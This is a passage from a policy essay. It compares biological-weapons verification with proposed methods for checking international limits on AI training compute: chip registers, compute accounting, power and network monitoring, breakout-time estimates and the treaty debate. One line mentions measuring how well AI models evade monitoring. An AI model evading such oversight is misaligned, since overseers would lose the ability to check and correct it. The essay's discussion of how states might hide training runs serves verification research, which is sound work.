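Scientists have better tools than they had in 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points to open-source research and microbial forensics, which uses genetic and other traces to work out where a germ came from. Revill also notes a gap between what is technically possible and what member states think about it. The tools also have limits. For example, geneticists identified the Sverdlovsk strain but not why the laboratory kept it.

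UNIDIR (2026) describes several newer projects that featured at meetings held alongside the August session. In one, VERTIC, a verification research group in London, and King's College London adapted acquisition path analysis, a method from nuclear safeguards. The analyst maps the routes a state could take from obtaining an agent to having a weapon, lists what an outsider might observe at each step, and identifies which monitoring measures would detect those signs. The researchers tried the method on invented scenarios and found practical gaps in the existing annual declarations.

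This is a sensible way to compare proposals because supporters of a measure must specify which step it would reveal, and its cost and intrusiveness are easier to weigh. It works less well if the analyst overlooks a route or if a step leaves nothing to observe. A biological weapons programme has no ingredient comparable to the uranium or plutonium that nuclear weapons programmes need, which inspectors can account for by weight.

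Researchers at two universities in Hamburg are developing a way to monitor production inside factories. Their project, VERIBIO, uses AI to learn the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process and detect departures from it, which might mean that the operator has substituted a harmful strain. Ideally, inspectors could tell that the process had changed without learning the company's recipe. This could be useful at sites like Al Hakam in Iraq, where cameras could film the tanks but not identify what was growing in them.

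The Hamburg work is at an early stage. Contamination or a new batch of nutrients might also alter the fingerprint, so a real system would have to distinguish these from cheating. It would cover only plants that a state had declared and agreed to monitor. It would also help little where the declared strain is itself dangerous. For example, the operator of a plant that grows virulent bacteria and kills them to make vaccine could divert part of a batch without changing the strain.

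Another set of tools screens orders for synthetic DNA. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, offers companies free, open-source software that compares each order with sequences of concern. Screening makes it harder for an individual or a small group to buy the genetic material of a dangerous virus, but it is a weaker check on governments, which can make DNA in their own laboratories. Because the software checks only the sequence, the company must still decide whether a customer who orders part of a dangerous virus has a peaceful purpose, such as developing a test for it.

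NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that states should keep the treaty's intent-based definition because it adapts to new technology, but calls the difficulty of proving malicious intent the treaty's critical weakness. It proposes assessing indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Including negligence would let states address a badly run laboratory without first accusing its government of making weapons.

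Such indicators can organise evidence, but they are open to dispute, like the American and Russian lists of warning signs from 1993. A secretive defence laboratory would score badly on transparency even if it only tested vaccines, while a government that was carefully hiding a weapons programme could score well by publishing a great deal about its innocent work. The framework would be most useful for deciding which governments should answer further questions, if some body had the authority to ask them.

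### The tenth session

The Working Group, whose mandate ends in 2026, had five days of negotiation left when its August session closed. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, told the final meeting that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to the United Nations transcript. He remained optimistic, but warned that states would not repeat the work of the past four years. CBW Events reported that some delegates privately wondered whether another forum might serve better, and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. The Protocol covers the use of biological weapons, so its members could discuss investigations of alleged attacks without having to settle the dispute over Article X.

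The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He also noted that the convention still had no permanent scientific body, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

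The group had not adopted its report as of that day. The session was due to run until 11 December. The annual meeting of states parties, which is to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference, was scheduled for 14 to 16 December.

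## How a limit on the use of AI chips could be checked

AI chips are dual-use in much the same way as fermenters. A data centre can run an AI model for customers one week and train a more powerful one the next. No treaty restricts either activity, but researchers have drafted rules for such a treaty and begun to test equipment that could monitor compliance.

Most of these proposals include a use limit, usually a cap on the number of calculations used to train a model. Such a limit would let people keep using existing AI while stopping developers from building much stronger systems.

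### What a use limit counts

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a developer feeds the model text, measures how well it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Training usually begins with pretraining on vast amounts of text, followed by post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model produces answers.

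Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Inference takes about a third as many operations per token, because the chips do not have to calculate how to adjust the weights.

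A ceiling on operations gives inspectors a definite number to check. But the ceiling applies only to training, so they must also find out what the chips were used for.

### One draft agreement

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group which argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, published a complete draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main limits:

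- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free of control.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

The draft also has a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for post-training, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The draft would not cap the number of chips a country may own.

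These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their ceiling. They set it low because nobody knows how large a training run it would take to produce a dangerous model. Three other proposals set the ceiling between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. Two would also limit how many operations per second a cluster can perform, which works more like a stock cap because it restricts how many chips can work together.

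### Finding the chips

Monitoring known data centres achieves little if a state can train a model somewhere else. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register nearly every new chip.

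Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI knew which buildings housed just 15 per cent or so of the total, although it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining owners, but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

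Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

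Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. Servers around the world could also help verify a chip's location, because the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server. Current chips probably need better protection against tampering for this, though. A register of chips would reveal how much computing power a country has and where it is, which is militarily sensitive information, but it would not expose the country's AI models.

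### Declaring the work

Operators could then declare what their chips do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that an AI company log every job, including its chip-hours, chip type, time and who ran it. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their made-up example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute to make models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers, and leaves 7 per cent idle.

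An inspector could use such a log to draw up a material balance:

chip-hours available − declared work − declared idle time = unexplained chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. An operator passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. One weakness is that unused chip-hours leave nothing to measure, whereas Iraq's unused growth medium could be weighed. The inspector therefore needs separate evidence that supposedly idle chips were really idle.

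Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable now, but they do not cover companies that run their own data centres. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the AI company Anthropic reports how it divides its compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

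A full log would expose a company's research plans and customers, though published totals would reveal much less. The log is also easy to falsify. Dean and Larsen think their basic version would not withstand serious pressure to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

### Re-running samples

Verifiers can test a log by repeating some of the work in it. During a training run, the operator would save copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. The verifier would pick an interval at random, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the operator had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one:

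1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This is good evidence that the declared work took place, but it doesn't reveal undeclared work on other chips. The comparison can also be difficult because chips may produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also warns that an operator could design code or data to pass the test, and lists better defences as an open research problem.

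Of these methods, re-running exposes the most valuable secrets, because it requires the weights, code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small computing cluster that both sides have examined and can guard together. In 2025, they still listed building such clusters as an unfinished task.

### Measuring network traffic and power

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answer is only a little text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections within the group but a slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry answers to customers but is too slow for groups to train a model together efficiently. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see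 any code.

A device on the cables could also record what passes through them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that stores a time-stamped "hash" of all traffic entering or leaving a cluster. A hash is a short code computed from the data, which nobody can practically turn back into the original. Verifiers could later check whether the declared work matches the stored hashes. Storing hashes protects secrets well at the time of recording, but the later check needs more information. The method also cannot find clusters that have no gateway.

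Researchers have also begun to test whether electric current can provide evidence of how a chip is being used. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded about 23 hours of activity. Kimpson trained software to recognize the current pattern of the declared work, which was inference and idling, and to raise an alarm when the current departed from it. On the test day, the software detected all 188 hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

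These results are impressive, but they come from a single chip and a very small model. If every chip in a group of 100,000 had its own monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine signals from many chips. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be a weather forecast rather than AI training. More worryingly, the monitor could miss hidden training if the recordings used to define normal activity had included such training, so inspectors would have to supervise those recordings.

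Two earlier studies summarised by Kimpson used software that had learned from examples of both AI training and permitted work. The software was 97 to 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent against one disguise that was not among those examples. Measuring current reveals few secrets because the signal contains no text or code. Ordinary electricity meters are already in place and can help locate large clusters, but Ansari notes that they cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation.

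### Mechanisms inside the chip

Chips could also record their own activity, which Baker and colleagues think could eventually give the most precise evidence of how operators use them. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but its makers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an operator who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

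A faster option is to fit a secure processor beside an existing chip, inside a case that detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could probably be ready in under two years. In principle, it could confirm that a run stayed below the limit without revealing the model. But each state would have to trust that the manufacturer had not added a way to steal data or switch the chips off. China would probably want to examine American designs closely, and those designs are trade secrets too.

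### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Until such devices are ready, people would have to do much of the checking. The draft by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They could count machines, check the cables and make sure that equipment declared as switched off stayed off, but they could not tell what a chip was calculating by looking at it. A state would also worry that foreign officials who spent every day in its data centres might spy.

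Whistleblowers and interviews could help reveal hidden sites and false declarations. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A company would struggle to keep hundreds of engineers quiet about a secret project, while a security service might manage it with a small team. Employees could also reveal far more than the treaty requires, so Baker and colleagues want narrow, confidential reporting channels.

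### How quickly a state could break the limit

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. A run of 10²⁶ takes 100 times as long, or about 29 days. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller groups of chips.

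| Chips | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 128 | 23 days | 7½ months | 62 years |
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 495 years |

These are minimum times, because developers also have to prepare data, test their code and recover from breakdowns. But they could do much of the preparation in advance, and it might look like ordinary lawful work.

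Occasional visits would be nearly useless for enforcing the lower limit, 10²⁴, at the largest site, where a training run of that size would take seven hours. An inspector who came at one random moment each month would have about a 1 per cent chance of arriving during the run. Enforcing this limit therefore needs continuous monitoring, or records that the operator cannot falsify. A run of 10²⁶ would take 29 days, and the same inspector would have about a 96 per cent chance of arriving during it. Monthly or fortnightly visits could therefore work for a limit of 10²⁶, provided the inspectors could recognise a training run.

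The accounts would also have to be extremely accurate. The large data centre performs about 10²⁶ operations a month, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ is 1 per cent of a month's work. If the operator spread the run over a year, it would be less than 0.1 per cent of the year's total. The 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve would leave about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations a year unexplained. An error of that size might just be small enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶, but it is 76 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴.

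Even with perfect monitoring, the draft's limit would leave a breakout time of only seven hours. An alarm might sound within seconds, but governments would struggle to agree on a response before the training run ended. The state would then have a finished model, which it could copy onto ordinary storage drives, and inspectors could never be sure of finding every copy.

Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by requiring operators to keep chips switched off or divide them into groups with slow outside connections. A single group of 128 chips would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors could watch for anyone rewiring the groups into one large cluster. But the same group could reach the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ in 23 days, so slow connections would protect much better against new models than against improvements to existing ones. A cap on the number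 of chips would also help, since halving the number doubles the breakout time, but it would leave fewer chips for civilian use.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. Satellites can just about detect 10,000 chips, and that many could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in only three days. A group of 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building would need a month. Baker and colleagues designed their verification system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the draft's limit would require inspectors to detect much smaller projects.

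### When training looks like inference

To check a limit on using AI chips for training, inspectors must be able to distinguish training from inference. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in post-training, makes this harder because it involves both. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

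Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is inference. A chip doing it performs much the same calculations as a chip generating answers for customers, and the result may be ordinary text. A slow connection that can carry a chatbot's answers can therefore carry rollouts too. A power monitor might detect the chips that adjust the weights, but probably not the ones that only produce rollouts. Kimpson counted a period of activity as training only if it included at least one complete adjustment of the weights.

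Dean and Larsen classify rollouts as internal inference, along with tests and the coding assistants that a company's own staff use. Their log would also record whether the output of an inference job later feeds into training. Even an answer to a customer can become training data if the company saves the conversation. Inspectors who watched only the chip would then miss what the company did with the text afterwards.

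Training after pretraining can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses the effects of reinforcement learning.

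According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested the models under different settings.

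A treaty could count rollouts towards the ceiling, but inspectors would then have to trace which outputs a developer used for training. The draft's separate limit on post-training at least reflects this problem. Inspectors could also focus on the chips that adjust the weights, since every training run needs some. But adjusting the weights may take far fewer chips than producing the rollouts, so a state might do it at a small hidden site while producing the rollouts openly.

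### When a smaller run is enough

A fixed ceiling also becomes less effective as training methods improve, because developers can then reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

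Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute would by itself miss some capable models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers.

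*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the internet forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its most powerful ones might have used more, and that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. The correction is fair, but it is only temporarily reassuring if the compute needed keeps falling.

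Nesov guessed that methods new in 2026 helped about as much as tripling the compute. If methods improved that much every year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ after a little more than four years. The large data centre could then produce it in seven hours instead of 29 days, and 1,000 hidden chips could do it in a month instead of eight years.

Small secret projects might not benefit much from new methods, because many of these help large runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A method might save only a tenth of the computation at 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A state with a few hundred chips may therefore achieve less than progress at the leading companies suggests, though it would still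 gain something.

Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's members change the thresholds, and would also restrict research into better training methods. Satellite images cannot reveal such research, so inspectors would have to enforce the ban largely through interviews and whistleblowers. Lower thresholds would also be harder to enforce, because smaller sites could exceed them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall.

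Some proposals put less weight on the size of a training run. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan would combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does itself. This approach tracks capabilities more directly, but evaluators can test only the models they know about.

Another approach is to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean's blog post *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) considers a cap of 15 per cent. Such a cap would not depend on the number of operations in any one run, but an auditor would have to decide which projects make models more capable. They admit that this category is hard to define precisely. Many safety experiments also teach developers how to build stronger models.

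## What the two conventions imply for limits on chip use

Writers on AI governance draw opposite lessons from the two conventions. Some think the chemical treaty shows how to restrict one use of a technology without shutting down the industry that depends on it. Others point to the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid for years inside that kind of industry.

### The argument for limiting use

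Baker and colleagues argue for limits on chip use partly for the sake of harmless users. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. These restrictions target military buyers but also affect civilian ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could check how buyers used the chips, governments might achieve the same security aims while companies sold more. The Chemical Weapons Convention benefits makers of foam and medicines in the same way, because it bans phosgene as a weapon but lets them use it in manufacturing.

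The comparison is weaker for AI developers than for their customers. The chemical treaty costs industry little because hardly any company wants to sell mustard gas, whereas AI companies want to train more powerful models and a ceiling on training would stop them. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A use limit would still spare hospitals, banks and others content with existing models, but AI developers have much less reason to support it than chemical companies had to support the chemical treaty.

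The other main argument is that inspection has proved affordable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares chips to chemical precursors, because controlling an ingredient may be easier than controlling the finished product. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially on how the OPCW involves industry.

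Chemical inspections are cheap. Even if the OPCW spent its whole 2026 verification budget, about €33 million, on the 210 industry inspections planned for that year, each would cost less than €160,000. But the burden on companies is light partly because most sites can expect decades between inspections. A low training limit, however, needs continuous monitoring.

Continuous monitoring would probably be affordable too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international inspectors. Ten resident inspectors paid $3 million each would cost $30 million a year, about 1 per cent of the 2025 price of the 100,000 chips they would monitor. Having to expose company and government secrets would be a bigger drawback than the expense.

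Some of these authors credit the chemical regime with more than it has achieved. The evidence that its checks work is good for declared plants but much weaker for hidden ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that its layers of checks make it difficult for states to keep a covert programme undetected, yet Syria kept undeclared munitions for more than a decade. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists challenge inspections among the powers that were crucial in making such agreements effective, although no state has ever requested one.

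### The argument against

Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect Biopreparat on the treaty's lack of robust verification, and conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification methods, which could include inspections and continuous monitoring. Inspections alone might not be enough, since UN inspectors visited Al Hakam in Iraq for years before purchase records exposed its purpose. A data centre would have even better cover, because it could serve real customers and train a forbidden model on the same machines.

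Scher and colleagues raise breakout as a problem with their own proposal. If states dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, but if the chips stay in place, other countries may have little time to react. Scher and colleagues are still optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough, and they chose the more permissive rule to preserve the safe use of existing models.

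There is less reason for that optimism at the lowest limits. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights four years after the sarin attacks at Ltamenah, and Wasil and colleagues note that stronger enforcement usually depends on the UN Security Council, which can deadlock. No such process could stop a training run that takes seven hours. A use limit would need safeguards that work without a vote, such as keeping some chips switched off or slowing the connections between chips.

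A stock cap gives more time only if it covers the right things. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre should take 12. A state with chips in a warehouse could therefore break a cap on data centres within a year. To gain the decade that Scher and colleagues mention, governments would also have to close chip factories, which would hurt far more people than a ceiling on training.

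### Chips compared with chemicals and pathogens

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places the computing power behind leading models between missiles and biotechnology. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccine or a weapon. He observes that a training cluster is as visible as heavy industry but has mixed and often secret uses. The table sets out six more specific comparisons.

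| | Chemicals | Pathogens | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of forbidden work | Residues can last for years | Routine cleaning removes much of it | Power and network signals while the work runs |
| Sites | About 5,000 open to routine inspection | Thousands of relevant sites in the United States alone | A few very large sites and many small ones |
| Key input | Precursors, which production consumes | Live samples, which regrow | Chips, which few companies make and owners can reuse |
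| Conversion from lawful work | Often needs different equipment and protection | Possibly days | Different software, then hours or months of training |
| Holders of secrets | Mainly companies | Companies and defence laboratories | AI companies, their customers, armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| Definition of the ban | Purpose, with lists to guide inspection | Purpose, without lists | Usually a number of operations |

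Chips differ from both chemical and biological facilities in the physical traces they leave. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that biological laboratories can clean up after forbidden work. A chip needs no cleaning because it keeps no residue of past calculations. But while a chip is running, its power use and network traffic can reveal more than the outside of a fermenter does. Inspectors therefore need either instruments in place before a violation or records that the operator cannot alter. The trained model remains afterward, but the operator can copy the file and hide it.

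For now, chips are more like chemicals in the number of sites to inspect, and perhaps easier to check. A limit that only the largest clusters could break would involve far fewer places than the OPCW inspects. This advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors who started with clusters of 10,000 chips would have to watch clusters of about 40 after five years to keep the same control over what models can do, and the problem would look much more like biology.

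Chips are scarcer than the key inputs to chemical or biological weapons, since chemical precursors have many makers and a live culture can regrow from one vial. This scarcity is the best reason to think that verification could work for compute. But once a buyer has the chips, counting them would not reveal a forbidden training run, because the run doesn't use them up. Making mustard gas does use up thiodiglycol, which leaves a gap in the accounts. Chips are more like factory equipment than an ingredient, so inspectors must account for chip-hours. Ansari also warns that chip production may spread as China builds its own industry, and estimates that the present concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

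Chips resemble pathogens in how quickly they can be converted to a prohibited use. A chemical plant may need corrosion-resistant vessels and protective gear before it can make a nerve agent, but a data centre can switch from answering customers to training a model by loading different software. However, a batch of anthrax is dangerous as soon as someone makes it, whereas a model trained with slightly more than a limit of 10²⁴ operations may be weaker than models already on sale. If the drafters set the limit well below the level at which models become dangerous, breaking the rule can take much less time than doing serious harm.

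Chips also resemble pathogens more than chemicals in the secrets that inspections could expose. Chemical companies mostly had to protect recipes and customer lists, and they helped to design rules for doing so. Daley points out that AI inspections might also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support intelligence work. Governments refused comparable access to their biological defence laboratories. Monitoring devices that report only whether a run stayed below a limit might reduce the problem, but nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile state.

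A ban on AI training can be more precise than either convention, because a number of operations is easier to define than a purpose. However, nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, whereas the effects of mustard gas are well known. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations does not prove that the rule addressed the original concern.

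In their draft, Scher and colleagues try to cover this gap with a broader ban. Its first article forbids states to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, "by any means", and the limits on training come later. This resembles the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which a general ban covers new poisons and inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. The similar advantage is that a developer could not escape the ban by finding a method that needs less computing power. But although a chemist can test whether a substance is toxic, there is no agreed test for whether a research project is leading towards superintelligence.

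### Requiring holders to justify their chips

A treaty could also combine purpose and quantity, as the two conventions do. Each holder would declare the civilian work it expected to do and could keep only the types and quantities of chips that fitted that work. It would have to sell any surplus, switch it off or seal it. The number of chips could still grow, but a state could not build up a large reserve without explaining it.

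In the nearest published proposal, Al Ramiah and colleagues would give chipmakers production quotas. One of their models is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual quotas for controlled drugs according to projected legitimate use. The proposal would also limit how many chips each buyer could import and make excessive stockpiling a reason for penalties and closer scrutiny, though it would be difficult to decide when a stock is excessive.

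Suppose a company needs 60,000 chips on average to serve its customers and 80,000 at the busiest hour, and keeps another 8,000 in case of breakdowns. It can reasonably justify all 88,000, so if it owned 100,000, it would have to give up 12,000. But the lawful 88,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours, at the speeds assumed earlier for a large data centre. Even the 28,000 that are idle in an average hour could do it in about a day. As in a vaccine factory, a stock justified by legitimate needs can be more than enough for a violation.

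For chips, the conventions' limit on "types" might be more useful than their limit on "quantities". A company that only runs existing models for customers has little need for fast connections among thousands of chips, although the largest models need some chips to work closely together. Inspectors could allow the company only small groups of chips with slow links between the groups, and require a special reason for anything larger. This would lengthen the breakout time for new models without reducing the company's service to customers.

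Growing demand makes the quantity test harder to apply. A company has to order chips and begin building months before its customers arrive, so it must justify the order with a forecast. If the company in the example expected demand to double, it could claim 176,000 chips. If demand then grew by only 50%, it would have 44,000 too many, even though its forecast was honest. In 1932, the League of Nations experts raised much the same objection to a cap on chemical stocks.

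Demand for computing is also easy to create. Iraq's hospitals could not sensibly have used a hundred times more growth medium, but an AI company can always find more work for its chips by cutting prices, giving its own staff more AI assistants or letting each model spend longer on a question. All of that would be real civilian use, and a company that wanted a larger allowance would have a reason to encourage it.

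Negotiators could base the allowance on last year's verified use plus a fixed margin, rather than on the holder's forecast. This would be easy to check but would favour companies and countries that already have many chips. India objects to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason. An international body could instead set the permitted growth for everyone each year, but the rule would then be a stock cap that rises on a schedule.

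Finke studied the related question of when an agreement should raise its ceiling on training. He finds that the conditions that best track the danger tend to be the hardest to verify, and that companies with money at stake would work to meet any condition, whatever its intent. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would decide what conditions must be met before the limits can loosen. An allowance for chips could work the same way, since nobody can now say how much civilian computing the world will need in five years.

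A justification rule would therefore be a poor limit on large commercial operators, but it could expose a stock of chips that has no plausible civilian use. A ministry with 50,000 tightly linked chips and no customers would find it about as hard to show a civilian purpose as a government with a warehouse full of mustard gas. The ministry would probably claim a military purpose, so the treaty would have to specify which military uses are lawful and how much a state must reveal about them.

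### Those who doubt the comparison

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an inspectorate like the OPCW, but they argue that dual use is harder to handle in AI than in chemistry because sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. However, sarin is the easiest case. Chlorine, like a cluster, has both civilian and harmful uses, and the treaty covers it, though inspectors did not detect Syria's diversion of chlorine before the attacks.

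Their point about speed is stronger. They estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. The states parties took more than two years after the Salisbury attack to bring Novichok agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. An AI treaty revised at that pace could be out of date before each amendment took effect.

They also propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection. Challenge inspections have gone unused, and an automatic trigger would mean that no government had to accuse another. This is a sensible way around the political problem, but it depends on false alarms being rare, and it cannot reveal a hidden cluster that nobody monitors.

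Mueller raises a more basic objection, which Ansari calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over networked computers everywhere. Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents. But the largest models still depend on thousands of specialised chips, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with them. The objection therefore goes too far for now, though it would become much more serious if distributed training did keep up.

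Daley thinks better monitoring could even make agreement harder. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the treaty then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. In the failed test-ban talks of 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley sees both figures as political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

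Daley proposes designing monitors that separate evidence of compliance from other information, and testing them jointly before governments harden their positions. Chemical companies opened their plants for similar trials. But successful trials of biological inspections did not persuade the United States to accept the protocol, so good test results may not be enough to win governments' support.

James Lewis doubts that governments want an agreement. His *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) responds to calls for a treaty on the use of AI to design biological weapons, but his conditions for a treaty apply to AI agreements generally. He says the major powers must see the same danger, agree that they need to address it and keep the number of negotiators small. He thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and that China might enter talks mainly to slow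 the United States. He says China proposed thresholds in earlier talks on conventional arms that covered American weapons but not its own.

A ceiling on training could be open to the same tactic. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a limit set between their current levels would at first restrain only the United States. Daley adds that a country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to give it a permanent advantage.

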